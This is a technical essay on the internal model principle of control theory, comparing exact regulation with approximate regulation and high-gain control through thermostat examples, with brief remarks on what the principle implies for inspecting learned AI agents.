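# Exact and approximate regulation: does the need for an internal model survive a tolerance for error?

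## Regulation, tolerance and internal models

The internal model principle is a result in control theory, the branch of engineering and mathematics that studies how to keep a system close to a target despite outside influences. Bruce Francis and W. Murray Wonham established it in the mid-1970s. Roughly, a controller that removes its error completely, and still does so after small changes in the system it controls, must contain a mechanism that can generate the outside signals it works against. Engineers mostly use the result to design controllers. Biologists, neuroscientists and, more recently, people working on AI safety have taken it as a reason to expect a model of the environment inside anything that copes well with its environment. The problem with that reading is that the result requires an error of exactly zero, which no physical device or trained program reaches.

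### The parts of a regulation problem

Control depends on feedback, which Åström and Murray (2006), in *Feedback Systems*, define as a connection of two or more dynamical systems that influence each other. One example they give is the centrifugal governor of the 1780s, in which a steam engine's shaft spins a pair of weights. When the engine runs too fast, the weights move apart and a linkage closes the throttle, so the engine slows and the weights fall back. This works without measuring the load on the engine. However, a badly designed feedback loop can cause oscillations or runaway behavior, and feedback also introduces sensor noise into the system.

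A room with a heat pump is simpler still. Let x be the number of degrees by which the room is warmer than its target temperature, and suppose that

ẋ = u + d

The dot denotes a rate of change. The control input u is the rate at which the heat pump warms or cools the room, and the disturbance d is the rate at which everything else, such as draughts and sunshine, does so. The room is the *plant*, the system under control. The *regulation error* e is the gap between what the plant does and what it should do, so here e = x. The controller receives e and sets u, but it has no measurement of d. If it had one and the heat pump were perfect, it could set u = −d.

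Control theorists describe the source of the disturbance as a dynamical system, the *exosystem*. For a steady draught the exosystem is ḋ = 0, whose solutions are all the constants. For a disturbance that follows a daily cycle, the exosystem needs two variables, with ẇ₁ = w₂, ẇ₂ = −ω²w₁ and d = w₁. Its solutions are all the sine waves of frequency ω. The equations fix only the kind of signal. The exosystem's starting state determines how strong the draught is or when the daily cycle peaks, and the controller has to cope with every starting state.

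The exosystem can generate references as well as disturbances. Following a daily temperature schedule and compensating for a daily swing in outdoor temperature are the same mathematical problem for a thermostat, because in both cases an outside signal drives the error e away from zero.

### Exact, approximate and practical regulation

Bin, Astolfi and Marconi (2021), in *About Robustness of Control Systems Embedding an Internal Model*, classify controllers by the bound that the error eventually respects. All trajectories must stay bounded, and in addition

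lim sup |e(t)| ≤ ε as t → ∞

The lim sup is the largest size to which the error keeps returning once the start-up transients have died away. A controller that meets this condition for some ε achieves *approximate regulation*, and ε is its *tolerance*. If ε = 0, the error tends to zero and the controller achieves *exact* or *asymptotic regulation*. In *practical regulation*, an engineer can make ε any positive number, however small, by tuning the controller's parameters.

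Approximate regulation means little unless the error bound ε is specified, because even a very bad loop has an error below some ε if its trajectories stay bounded. Practical regulation is a property of a design with an adjustable parameter, and each setting leaves an error. In the room, the controller u = −ke pushes back in proportion to the error, with *gain* k. If a draught cools the room by one degree an hour, the temperature settles 1/k degrees below target, so the error is half a degree at k = 2, a twentieth of a degree at k = 20, and not zero at any finite k.

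The principle also needs *robustness*, meaning that performance persists when the plant differs slightly from the one the engineer designed for. In the classical usage that Bin and colleagues describe, a robust regulator still drives e to zero after any small enough change in the plant's equations, provided the exosystem stays the same. Changes to the exosystem, such as an unknown ω, are traditionally treated separately as adaptive regulation. Bin and colleagues generalise the definition to cover any long-run property, including an error that stays below ε. They also state that a "small change" is meaningful only once one specifies which changes count and how to measure them. If closeness is defined so strictly that no other plant counts as near the original, every working controller is trivially robust.

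### The principle

Francis and Wonham (1975), in *The internal model principle for linear multivariable regulators*, derived the principle for linear plants with several inputs and outputs. They found that stability and exact regulation both survive small changes in the plant's parameters only if the controller uses feedback of the regulated variable and the feedback loop contains a "suitably reduplicated model" of the exosystem, the dynamics that generate the references and disturbances. "Reduplicated" means that a controller for p regulated variables needs p copies of the exosystem's dynamics, as *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) notes in restating the principle. Francis and Wonham's 1976 paper in *Automatica*, *The internal model principle of control theory*, restated the result and extended it to weakly nonlinear systems with constant disturbances and references.

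"Internal model" has a narrow meaning here. Sontag, in *Adaptation and Regulation with Signal Detection Implies Internal Model*, puts it most plainly: the system contains a subsystem, driven only by the error, that can itself generate every signal in the class while the error is zero. For a constant disturbance that subsystem is an integrator, a component that adds up the error over time. In the room the controller becomes

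u = −ke − k₁z, with ż = e

While e is nonzero, z keeps changing, and so does the heat pump's output. Once e is zero, z stays constant, and the term −k₁z supplies the constant input that cancels the draught. The integrator can hold any constant value, so it works for any constant draught. It fails for a sine wave, because the input must then keep varying while e stays at zero. The controller needs its own oscillator, for example η̇₁ = η₂ and η̇₂ = −ω²η₁ + e, with u = −ke − aη₂. When e = 0, the equations for η₁ and η₂ are the same as the exosystem's.

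| Controller for ẋ = u + d | Long-run error, constant d | Long-run error, sine wave of frequency ω |
|---|---|---|
| Gain only: −ke | Constant, smaller for larger k | Sine wave, smaller for larger k |
| Gain and integrator | Zero | Sine wave |
| Gain and oscillator at ω | Constant, smaller for larger k | Zero |

All three loops are stable when the gains k, k₁ and a are positive. Each model works only for its own class of signals, so a controller that had to handle both a steady draught and a daily cycle would need both models.

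Neither the integrator nor the oscillator describes the room, because the principle concerns a model of the exosystem. According to *The Algorithmic Regulator*, knowledge of the plant helps the designer stabilise the loop, but only the model of the exosystem is necessary. Papers on the principle often quote the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who wrote in 1943 of a working model of reality in the mind that lets a person predict events, which is a very different kind of model. *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (2025) compares the control-theoretic notion with the "world models" of AI research and says it is unclear whether "model" always refers to the same formal concept.

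Sontag points out that a system which outputs zero whatever its input regulates perfectly without containing any generator, so the theorem needs a further assumption, here robustness, to exclude it. For a less trivial example, suppose an engineer installs a sensor for d in the room and sets u = −d − ke. If the heat pump matches its label, the error vanishes with no integrator in the controller. If the pump is five per cent stronger than its label, the cancellation is off by five per cent and a permanent error appears, which an integrator would have removed. Requiring robust exact regulation therefore excludes this controller and, by the theorem, every other alternative to the internal model, at least for linear systems. This is because a controller driven by the error alone receives no outside signal when the error is zero, and must then produce the right output by itself, as the proof makes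 precise.

### Gain or model

Engineers knew part of this long before the theorem. By the 1930s, research at Bell Telephone Laboratories had given linear feedback a firm mathematical basis, and Wonham (2018), in *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory*, summarises what followed for regulation. Error feedback alone reduces the final error, and the sensitivity to the plant's parameters, only if the loop gain is high. The *loop gain* L is the factor by which the loop amplifies a signal of a given frequency on one trip around, and *high gain* means that a small error already produces a large correction. Error feedback with an internal model brings the final error to exactly zero and needs only moderate average loop gain. Bin, Huang and colleagues (2021) repeat the observation in their survey, *Internal Models in Control, Bioengineering, and Neuroscience*.

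Boyd's lecture notes *Integral action* illustrate the difference with a heated plate. Proportional feedback with a gain of 3 cuts the long-run temperature error from a steady disturbance to a quarter of its uncontrolled value. A controller with a proportional gain of 1 plus an integrator cuts it to zero. Raising the gain of the first controller reduces its error further, but the plate responds with a lag, and a stability calculation on Boyd's equations shows that the loop becomes unstable once the gain reaches 10. Proportional feedback alone therefore cannot bring the error below one eleventh of its uncontrolled value. The equation for the room has no such lag, so k can grow without limit there. According to lecture slides from the Technion, high-gain feedback can compensate for a disturbance without measuring it and without a model of the plant, provided that the loop remains stable at that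 gain.

An internal model also has drawbacks. Wonham notes that it makes the controller more complex, partly because the enlarged loop needs a compensator to keep it stable. In Boyd's example, an integrator with too little weight takes a long time to remove the error, and one with too much makes the temperature oscillate. The contrast between "high gain" and "moderate gain" is also not absolute. An integrator has infinite gain for constant signals, as Boyd notes, and modest gain for fast ones, so it amplifies most at the frequency of the disturbance. The tradeoff can reverse outside the linear setting. According to *Approximate Nonlinear Regulation via Identification-Based Adaptive Internal Models* (2019), adding internal-model units to a nonlinear design typically raises the gain needed for stability, which can make a cruder controller preferable despite its larger final error.

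Accuracy is a further difficulty. In *Regulation without calibration*, Sepulchre, Cecconi and colleagues (2025) stress that exact regulation requires an exact model, which they regard as unrealistic wherever the environment is complex and variable. The integrator avoids this problem because it has no parameter to get wrong, which partly explains its success in industry. The oscillator's frequency, however, must match the true ω. If it is one per cent off, the room's temperature never quite settles, though the remaining swing is small when the mismatch is small. Such a controller has an *approximate internal model*, meaning that it generates the needed signal to within a small error while the regulation error is small. Sepulchre and colleagues describe a general trade-off among the size of the error, the uncertainty about the outside signals, the feedback gain and the number of parameters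 to calibrate.

### What is left when the error is not zero

Informally, the principle holds that a *good* controller incorporates a model of whatever generates the signals it has to track. Wonham uses that wording himself, and a page later explains that "good" means perfect tracking. The theorem therefore assumes something that real systems achieve only in the limit of infinite time and with ideal components. What does it imply about a system that tracks well but imperfectly?

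Taken literally, the internal model principle implies nothing about approximate regulation. The controller u = −ke has no memory or internal dynamics, yet in the room it meets every positive tolerance if k is large enough, so the model required at ε = 0 seems unnecessary there even at ε = 0.001. The heated plate, however, tolerates only limited gain, and this controller cannot bring its error below one eleventh. Some tolerances may be so tight, relative to the gain a system can tolerate, that something like a model becomes necessary again. How tight they have to be, and how good the model then has to be, is known quantitatively in some settings and remains open in others.

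Researchers in agent foundations, the part of AI safety that studies agents mathematically, have raised the same worry. The post *Seven ways to improve the Internal Model Principle* examines whether the principle can serve as a "selection theorem", a result that infers a system's inner structure from the behaviour it was selected for. One obstacle is the premise that the controller runs without outside input when the tracking error is zero. In practice the error only becomes small, so the controller is always making corrections. The post suggests rounding small errors down to zero, but adds that this may not be safe in every system, since the rounded-off errors could build up in a chaotic one.

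Any account of learned AI systems has to allow for some error, because training ends after a finite number of steps with some failures remaining, and a finite number of test trials can only put a bound on the failure rate. If an agent passes 300 independent trials without a failure, the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on its failure rate is still about 1 per cent. Whether competence implies a model matters a good deal for such systems. If it does, good measured performance shows that the agent has a representation of its environment, which researchers could look for and perhaps inspect to learn what the agent expects its actions to bring about. If high gain or some counterpart of it can produce the same scores, the search may turn up nothing. A theorem that assumes perfect performance cannot settle which case holds for these systems, so the 2025 and 2026 results on AI agents start from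 a bounded failure rate.

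## Why zero error forces an internal model

The internal model principle has more than one proof. Sontag calls it a "mold" for many possible theorems, each with its own technical conditions and its own sense of what it means to contain a model. The proof for linear systems considers each frequency separately, and the proof for nonlinear systems is based on the steady state. Wonham also gives a version that uses only sets and maps. Each proof has a step that works only if the error is exactly zero, and a tolerance for error changes the result at that step.

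### Linear systems, one frequency at a time

A stable linear system turns a sine wave into another sine wave of the same frequency, with a different size and timing. The system's *transfer function* is a ratio of two polynomials in a variable s, and its value at s = iω gives these changes at frequency ω. A constant signal counts as a sine wave of frequency zero.

Suppose that the room with the heat pump also leaks heat through its walls, so that

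ẋ = −x + u + d

with time in hours. The transfer function from u to x is P = 1/(s + 1). If the controller has the transfer function C, so that u = −Ce, the loop gain is L = PC, and solving for the error gives

e = S · Pd, where S = 1/(1 + L)

Here Pd is the effect the disturbance would have without a controller, and the *sensitivity* S is the factor by which the controller changes that effect.

Let ω₀ be the frequency of the exosystem. The uncontrolled effect is not zero at this frequency, so the error vanishes only if S(iω₀) = 0. Since S = 1/(1 + L), L must be infinite at iω₀. This step requires zero error, because any finite L, however large, would leave some error. A ratio of polynomials is infinite only at a *pole*, where its denominator is zero. So L has a pole at iω₀, and if the plant has none there, the controller must supply it. A component with such a pole is a generator, because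 it can keep producing a sine wave of frequency ω₀ with no input.

For a steady draught, ω₀ = 0. A controller with gain only, C = k, has L(0) = k, so a draught that would have cooled the room by one degree still cools it by 1/(1 + k) of a degree. Adding an integrator gives C = k + k₁/s, which has a pole at zero, so the error disappears.

For a daily cycle, ω₀ is 2π/24, or about 0.26 radians per hour. With k = 2, the gain alone leaves 34 per cent of the uncontrolled swing. An integrator with k₁ = 1 reduces this to 22 per cent but cannot eliminate it, because k₁/s is finite at every frequency except zero. The oscillator instead adds the term as/(s² + ω₀²). Its denominator is zero at s = iω₀, so none of the swing remains.

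Sontag gives a version of this argument that does not require anyone to say which part of the system is the plant and which the controller. Let p/q be the transfer function from the disturbance to the error, with no common factor in p and q, and let π be the polynomial whose roots are the exosystem's frequencies: s for constants, s² + ω₀² for sine waves. The error dies out only if p cancels every root of π, so π must be a factor of p. Dividing q by p gives q = ap + b, and the equation e = (p/q)d then becomes

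e = (1/a)(d − (b/p)e)

This describes a feedback loop whose return path takes the error through b/p. Since b and p share no factor, the roots of π remain as poles of that path, which therefore contains the generator. The cancellation is the step that needs zero error. If p has a root close to iω₀ but not at it, nothing cancels and a small sine wave stays in the error permanently.

### Nonlinear systems in the steady state

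Nonlinear systems have no transfer functions. Bin and colleagues instead follow the whole loop after the transients have died out. The exosystem obeys ẇ = s(w) and the plant obeys ẋ = f(w, x, u). The controller receives only the error:

ẋc = fc(xc, e), u = hc(xc, e)

Suppose that all trajectories stay bounded and that each exosystem state goes with a single long-run state of the plant and the controller. Exact regulation means that e is zero throughout this long-run motion, so the controller's equations reduce to

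ẋc = fc(xc, 0), u = hc(xc, 0)

Setting e = 0 in the controller's equations, fc and hc, requires the error to be exactly zero, and it leaves them with no outside signal. The exosystem is still moving, however, and the plant needs a particular input, u*(w), to hold the error at zero. The controller's output must equal u*(w) at every moment, so the controller generates that signal by itself.

In a nonlinear system, u*(w) can be a more complicated signal than anything the exosystem produces. Suppose a plant obeys ẋ = −x³ + u and has to follow the reference sin ωt. It needs the input ω cos ωt + sin³ ωt, and sin³ ωt contains a component at frequency 3ω. A controller with a single oscillator at ω, which is an exact copy of the exosystem, would leave an error, so the controller needs a second oscillator at 3ω. The theorem requires a generator for the control signal, which coincides with a copy of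 the exosystem only in simple cases.

The error may only tend to zero, so an actual run may never satisfy e = 0. Sontag therefore considers the limiting states, which a bounded trajectory keeps coming close to. Since the error tends to zero and depends continuously on the state, it is exactly zero at each of these states, and a trajectory that starts among them stays among them. The equations therefore allow a motion with e = 0 at all times, and the argument applies to that motion. Sontag assumes here that the exosystem also keeps returning close to where it started, as constants and sine waves do. If the error only stays below ε, the same reasoning yields limiting states with |e| ≤ ε, and one can no longer replace e by zero in the controller's equations.

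### States and maps

Wonham's abstract version uses discrete time steps instead of differential equations. A total state x consists of the states of the exosystem, the controller and the plant, and a map α takes each total state to the next one. A second map, γ, takes each total state x to the controller's state, γ(x). The set K contains the total states in which the tracking error is zero. Perfect regulation means that, from any starting state, the system ends up in a part of K that it never leaves, called the attractor. Wonham also assumes that the attractor contains exactly one total state for each state of the exosystem.

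Two conditions do most of the work:

- *Feedback structure*: inside K, the controller's next state depends only on its present state. If x and x′ are both in K and γ(x) = γ(x′), then γ(α(x)) = γ(α(x′)). The reason is that the error is the controller's only outside input, and in K it is zero.
- *Detectability*: different total states on the attractor eventually show up as different controller states. Someone who saw only the sequence γ(x), γ(α(x)), γ(α(α(x))) and so on could work out which x it started from.

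Now suppose that two total states on the attractor have the same controller state. By the feedback structure condition, their next controller states are also the same. The system stays on the attractor, so the condition applies at every later step and the two sequences of controller states always agree. By detectability, the two total states must then be equal. So each total state on the attractor, and hence each state of the exosystem, has its own controller state. The controller also steps between these states exactly as the exosystem does, so it is a faithful copy.

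A heating schedule with a different setting for each hour of the day has an exosystem with 24 states. A controller with only 12 states would have to be in the same state at two different hours, say 3 a.m. and 3 p.m. With zero error as its input, it would produce the same settings from then on in both cases, although the schedule requires different ones. If the schedule repeated every 12 hours, 12 states would be enough. The detectability condition would then fail for the 24-hour clock, and Wonham's remedy is to replace the exosystem with its "observable factor", here a 12-hour clock.

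The proof is so short that some readers suspect it of circularity. In the comments under *The Internal Model Principle*, Harwood's explanation of the theorem for AI safety researchers, one reader wrote that it seems to assume its conclusion: determinism, detectability and autonomy are each one-to-one correspondences, and the theorem merely chains them together. Harwood replied that this "sounds about right", and that the additional claim is that real controllers meet these conditions when they do their job. That seems a fair account. The mathematics is easy, and the theorem is only as informative as the conditions are realistic. (Imran Thobani has a further objection, that even passive objects can satisfy them.)

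Harwood corrected the claim that controller and environment must match one to one. Two different controller states could accompany the same environment state, for example if both lead to the same next state. Wonham rules this out by assuming that each environment state occurs with only one state of the whole system. *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* describes that assumption as strong and hard to motivate in practice. Without it, the paper still derives a model, but of the whole regulated system, including the plant and the controller itself, rather than of the environment alone.

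### Why robustness is needed as well

All these arguments assume that the controller receives only the error or, in Sontag's case, that the disturbance has some effect on the error for the controller to remove. They do not apply to a controller with a sensor for the disturbance. *Output Regulation of Linear Systems with Non-periodic Non-smooth Exogenous Signals* (Niu, Astolfi and Scarciotti, 2025) constructs such a controller for a general linear plant. The controller measures the plant's state and the outside signals, and multiplies them by coefficients that the designer computes from the plant's exact equations. The error tends to zero, although the controller contains no generator. However, this depends on the coefficients being exact, just as the draught sensor in the room depended on the heat pump matching its label.

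Wonham therefore distinguishes two assertions. The first is the result above, that perfect regulation with error feedback implies an internal model. The second is that robust perfect regulation implies both error feedback and an internal model, so he does not need to assume the feedback structure. To prove the second, he fixes a state of the exosystem and varies the parameters of the exosystem and the plant. He assumes that this variation is rich enough to take the exosystem and plant states in the controller's update rule through all their possible values. Regulation stays perfect throughout, and the controller's next state must be the same every time, so it can depend only on the controller's current state.

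Even a controller that receives only the error doesn't need a generator of its own if the plant already contains an exact one. A room with no leak and no draught follows ẋ = u, where x is now the temperature above that of the outdoors. If the target is a constant 10 degrees, the controller u = −ke reaches it exactly. Holding the temperature there takes no heating, and a controller without memory can produce the zero signal needed. In terms of frequency, the room is itself an integrator and supplies the pole. If the walls leak slightly, so that ẋ = −0.1x + u, holding 10 degrees takes a constant input of 1 degree per hour, and with k = 2 the room settles almost half a degree short. No plant can be relied on to be a perfect integrator, so robust regulation requires the controller to have its own.

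Robustness also explains why the controller needs a separate copy of the model for each regulated variable. Suppose one steady wind cools two rooms, the second at twice the rate of the first. A single integrator can serve both heat pumps if the designer wires its output to them in the ratio 1 to 2. If the second pump turns out to be five per cent stronger than its label, the right ratio is 1 to 1.9, and no integrator output can bring both errors to zero with the original wiring. Two integrators, one for each error, can adjust the pumps separately. *Robust Decoupled Input Filtering for Internal Model Principle-Based Output Regulation* (2026) therefore states that the size of the internal model grows with both the exosystem and the number of regulated outputs. Much of what the principle requires of a controller is thus needed only because the plant is not known exactly. Niu and colleagues accordingly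 distinguish the "internal model property", which is enough for a known plant, from the principle for uncertain plants.

### What changes when some error remains

Suppose the error only has to stay within some ε greater than zero. In the argument by frequency, let A be the size of the uncontrolled effect at ω₀. The controller meets the tolerance if |S(iω₀)| ≤ ε/A, which is the same as |1 + L(iω₀)| ≥ A/ε. The loop gain L must now be large rather than infinite, so it does not need a pole at iω₀, though how large L can be in a real loop is a separate question. The gain may be large enough because the controller amplifies every signal strongly, or because it has a pole close to iω₀, which is an approximate internal model. Both kinds of controller can satisfy the inequality, so we cannot tell which one is at work just because the tolerance is met.

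In the steady-state argument, the controller now obeys ẋc = fc(xc, e(t)) with a small but nonzero e(t), so it does not have to run without input. In the original room without a leak, the controller u = −ke leaves an error of d/k under a steady draught d. Multiplying this error by −k gives exactly the −d required to cancel the draught. The exosystem generates the disturbance, the error is a scaled-down copy of it, and the controller only has to amplify that copy.

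The abstract argument's feedback structure condition fails when some error is allowed. If K contains every state with an error of at most ε, two states in K can have the same controller state but different errors, such as +0.01 and −0.01, and the controller then moves differently in the two cases. The one-to-one correspondence depended on states with the same controller state having the same future, which is no longer guaranteed. *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* gives an example of a control strategy that violates the condition. When there is noise and the target includes a margin for error, the controller must react to the noise to keep the system inside the margin, so it is not autonomous.

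In the post on selection theorems discussed earlier, Harwood objected that real tracking errors never quite reach zero. This is not a problem for the steady-state proof as long as the error tends to zero, because Sontag's limiting states handle that case. It is more serious for Wonham's abstract version, which uses a finite set of states and requires the system to reach the attractor in finitely many steps. The objection is decisive where the error settles at some level above zero, as it does in any loop with persistent noise.

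Harwood's repair is to round small errors down to zero, which also requires treating an almost autonomous controller as autonomous. The theorem would then apply to this coarser description. Whether the rounded-off errors build up depends on the exosystem, and Harwood fears that they do in chaotic systems.

In the room, the rounding does little harm. Suppose the controller ignores errors below 0.05 degrees, and its stored value for the draught is wrong by 0.001 degrees per hour. The temperature then takes 50 hours to drift from the target to the edge of the tolerated range, where the controller makes a correction. During those 50 hours the controller runs alone and generates very nearly the right signal, so the coarse description is accurate for most purposes.

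Even here, the stored value does not improve by itself. Sepulchre and colleagues point out that a self-running generator of lasting, varying signals is never *contractive*, meaning that two copies started differently do not converge. For example, two identical oscillators that start out of step stay out of step. In one of their simulations, a controller contains an exact copy of a reference pendulum and applies the same known torque to that copy. Without error feedback, the controlled pendulum followed the reference in small swings but not in large ones. The exact model of the dynamics was not enough because it also had to be in the right state.

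Chaos makes this much worse. A simple example is the *doubling map*, which doubles a number between 0 and 1 and keeps only the fractional part. Let this be the exosystem, and let the controller contain a perfect copy of the rule but start 0.001 away from the true value. If that gap counts as zero and the copy runs alone, the following happens:

| Step | Exosystem | Controller's copy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
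| 0 | 0.200 | 0.201 | 0.001 |
| 3 | 0.600 | 0.608 | 0.008 |
| 6 | 0.800 | 0.864 | 0.064 |
| 8 | 0.200 | 0.456 | 0.256 |
| 9 | 0.400 | 0.912 | 0.488 |

The gap in the last row is the distance around a circle on which 0 and 1 are the same point, so it can never exceed 0.5. An error of one part in a thousand reaches its maximum in about ten steps, and the copy's state is then useless for estimating the exosystem's. Making the starting gap a thousand times smaller delays this by only ten steps. In the room, by contrast, an error a thousand times smaller would let the controller run alone a thousand times longer.

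Harwood's worry is therefore justified for exosystems of this kind. To stay within a fixed tolerance of the doubling map, a controller has to keep using the small errors that the rounding discards, so it is wrong to treat it as autonomous. The controller may well contain the doubling rule, and a designer would probably include it, but the rounded version of the theorem cannot prove this.

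## How high gain gives small error without a model

As the first section showed, in the room with the heat pump, ẋ = u + d, the controller u = −kx leaves an error of 1/k under a constant disturbance of size 1 (one degree per hour). A sine wave disturbance of size 1 and frequency ω leaves a smaller error, a sine wave of size 1/√(k² + ω²). A gain of k = 100 therefore keeps both errors within a tolerance of 0.01 degrees, even though the controller has no memory.

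The same gain works for every disturbance that never exceeds 1 in size. Whenever x is above 1/k, the term −kx outweighs the disturbance and x falls. Likewise, x rises whenever it is below −1/k. The disturbance may be irregular or even chaotic, and the designer needs to know only its maximum size.

### Where the control signal comes from

The heat pump still behaves almost exactly as it would under a controller with a perfect model. Under the constant disturbance, as in the previous section, u settles at exactly −d, here −1. For a sine wave with ω = 1 and k = 100, u follows −d with a lag of 36 seconds and almost the same amplitude. The plant's equation gives u = ẋ − d, so any controller that keeps the temperature nearly constant must produce a signal close to −d, whether or not it contains a model.

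The match gets worse for fast disturbances. At ω = 100, u has only 71 per cent of the right size and lags by an eighth of a cycle. The error is still only 0.007 degrees, because the room barely responds to such a fast signal. Its temperature would swing by only 0.01 degrees without a controller.

If the sensor fails and reports zero error from then on, the controller's output shows whether it stored the signal or only passed it through. The output of the high-gain controller, u = −kx, drops to zero at once, and the room's temperature starts to drift by a degree an hour. A controller with an integrator that has already settled keeps supplying −1, so the temperature stays where it is. The high-gain controller needs some error to counteract the disturbance because its output depends only on the current error.

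### When the size of the disturbance is unknown

To choose k = 100, the designer has to know that the disturbance stays below 1. Without such a bound, the controller can raise its own gain. Berger, Ilchmann and Ryan (2023), in *Funnel control*, discuss the rule k̇ = x², under which the gain grows for as long as there is an error. They apply it to the same equation, ẋ = u + d, with a disturbance that builds up to 3, and obtain

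x = (1 + t)^(−1/3), k = 3((1 + t)^(1/3) − 1)

The error tends to zero without any generator in the controller, but the gain grows without limit. If time is measured in hours, the error takes a million hours to fall to 0.01, and k is then 297.

The remedy is to accept a tolerance, λ. In *λ-tracking* the gain grows only while |x| exceeds λ, and Berger and colleagues prove that it then converges to a finite value. For the room, their inequality implies that if the temperature starts on target and the gain starts at zero, the gain k never exceeds 2D/λ, where D is the largest size of the disturbance. For D = 1 and λ = 0.01 the limit is 200, only twice the gain that a designer who knew D would have chosen. So for this kind of controller, allowing an error turns an infinite gain into a finite one. The controller now stores a number, the strength of the feedback, but this number contains no information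 about the disturbance's frequency or present value.

A gain that can only rise stays high after the disturbance has faded. The *funnel controller* avoids this by setting k = 1/(ψ(t) − |e|), where ψ(t) is an error limit the designer chooses in advance. The gain becomes large only when the error comes close to the limit, and falls again when the error moves away from it.

Lee and Trenn (2019) prove in *Asymptotic Tracking via Funnel Control* that if ψ itself tends to zero, the error does too, for a broad class of nonlinear plants and with no model of the reference. In their example, the plant is ẏ = 2 + sin t + u, the target is zero and ψ(t) = 3.5e^(−3t). The control input converges to −(2 + sin t), although nothing in the controller can generate a sine wave.

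This apparent counterexample to the internal model principle works because the controller in effect uses the ratio e/ψ, which does not tend to zero. In the example, the ratio ends up varying between 0.5 and 0.75, so the controller still receives a full-size signal that reflects the disturbance. The proof in the previous section relied on the controller having no such input once the error was gone. Magnifying the error this way requires a gain of more than 400 at t = 2 and about two million at t = 5. Berger and colleagues point out that arbitrarily small disturbances can then push the error past its limit, so the controller is not robust in the sense that the principle requires. Lee and Trenn themselves regard the difference between exact and practical tracking as "only academic" once measurements are inaccurate.

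### Noise, delay and saturation

The controller multiplies sensor noise by the gain k, just as it multiplies the error. If the measurement contains rapid noise of size 0.01, then at k = 100 the heat pump receives a command that jitters by about 1, as much as the disturbance it is supposed to cancel. Slow noise shifts the room temperature instead. If the thermometer always reads 0.01 degrees too high, the controller holds the room 0.01 degrees too cold, and neither a higher gain nor an integrator can correct this.

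Delay sets a firmer limit. Suppose that the heat pump responds to each temperature reading three minutes (0.05 hours) late. A sine wave in u appears in x a quarter of a cycle later, because the room accumulates heat. The delay adds another quarter of a cycle at a frequency of π/(2 · 0.05), or about 31 radians per hour, so at that frequency the correction arrives half a cycle late and reinforces the error. The loop gain there is k/31, so if k exceeds 31, the oscillation grows with each trip around the loop. Proportional feedback alone therefore cannot bring the error from a constant disturbance of size 1 below about 0.03, and the gain of 100 that worked without delay makes the room temperature unstable.

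An integrator removes the error entirely at a much lower gain. Take u = −10x − 10z, where ż = x:

| Controller, with a delay of 0.05 | Long-run error, constant disturbance of 1 | Factor by which the gains could rise before instability |
|---|---|---|
| k = 10 | 0.1 | 3.1 |
| k = 30 | 0.033 | 1.05 |
| k = 100 | Unstable | – |
| k = 10 with integral gain 10 | 0 | 3.1 |

Adding the integrator to the loop with k = 10 barely reduces the safety margin, and the delay could still nearly triple before the loop became unstable. The main drawback is that the error takes a little over two hours to fall below 0.01 after a constant disturbance begins, whereas the loop with k = 10 alone settles at its permanent error of 0.1 within half an hour. The limit that delay imposes is one case of a general limit on how far feedback can suppress disturbances, which the next section describes with the sensitivity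 integral.

Real actuators also have a maximum output. If the heat pump can change the temperature by at most 2 degrees per hour, then at k = 100 it reaches full power once the error is 0.02 degrees, and beyond that point the controller is effectively an on-off switch. If the disturbance exceeds 2 degrees per hour, the error grows whatever the controller contains, because cancelling d takes an input as large as d. The basic theory of funnel control assumes unlimited inputs, as Berger and colleagues acknowledge. An integrator keeps accumulating error while the pump is at full power, so the temperature may overshoot afterwards.

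### What high gain requires of the plant

Even with perfect sensors and no delay, high gain works only on certain plants. It requires very little numerical information about them. According to Berger and colleagues, the coefficients of a linear plant and even the number of its state variables may be unknown. The designer still needs to know some facts about the plant's structure.

One of these is the *control direction*, the sign of the control's effect. If an installer wires the heat pump backwards, so that ẋ = −u + d, the controller u = −kx produces ẋ = kx + d, and the error grows exponentially, faster for larger k. A controller can find the sign by trial. It increases a number κ while there is an error, and multiplies the error by κ² cos κ, which alternates between positive and negative with growing amplitude. Eventually the gain is strong enough and has the right sign, and κ stops growing,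 but the controller pushes in the wrong direction part of the time. In 1983 Stephen Morse conjectured that no smooth controller could handle an unknown sign, and Roger Nussbaum disproved this the same year.

The designer also needs to know the plant's *relative degree*, the number of times one must differentiate the output before the input appears. For the room it is one, because u directly sets the rate of change of x. For a cart pushed along a frictionless track by a force u, it is two, since ẍ = u. The controller u = −kx makes the cart oscillate forever at frequency √k, and a higher gain only speeds up the oscillation. The controller also needs a term that opposes the cart's velocity. In general, the controller for a plant of relative degree r needs the output and its first r − 1 derivatives.

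A controller that cannot measure the derivatives can estimate them from the measured output with a fast filter called a *high-gain observer*. Khalil and Praly (2013) review these observers and cite a theorem that a fast enough observer, combined with a limit on the control input, recovers the behaviour of a controller with full measurements. The filter gives the controller some memory, but it estimates the plant's motion and does not generate the outside signal.

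Finally, the plant must have stable *zero dynamics*. These are the motions that remain inside the plant when the controller holds the output at exactly zero. Suppose a robot balances a broom upright on its hand, and the output is the position of the hand. If the hand stays still, the broom falls over, so the zero dynamics are unstable. Keeping the broom up requires moving the hand away from its target for a while, but high gain opposes every such movement. The higher the gain, the closer the broom comes to falling as it would if the hand were fixed. Control theorists call plants with stable zero dynamics *minimum phase*. The room has only one state variable, the output itself, so it has no zero dynamics.

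All these requirements concern the plant, whereas an internal model describes the exosystem.

### The same controller with and without a model

Removing the internal model from a controller and keeping the rest is a direct way to find out what the model contributes. Ma and Khalil (2010), in *On the transient response of a nonlinear output regulator*, do this for a controller that Serrani, Isidori and Marconi designed for a class of minimum-phase nonlinear plants. Their controller has an internal model, a high-gain feedback of part of the plant's state, and a high-gain observer that supplies the measurements for this feedback. The alternative controller has the same kind of feedback and observer but no internal model.

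When the feedback and observer gains are large enough, the two controllers produce trajectories that stay close together. The internal model therefore does not worsen the *transient*, the period when the system recovers from its starting state. Without the model, however, the controller achieves only practical regulation.

In the room example, suppose one controller uses k = 100 alone and another adds an integrator of gain 100. If a constant disturbance of size 1 begins when the temperature is on target, the errors after three minutes are 0.0099 degrees without the integrator and 0.0096 with it. Over the following hours, the first error stays at 0.01 and the second fades to zero, but they never differ by more than 0.01. Someone with a thermometer accurate to a tenth of a degree could not tell which controller was running.

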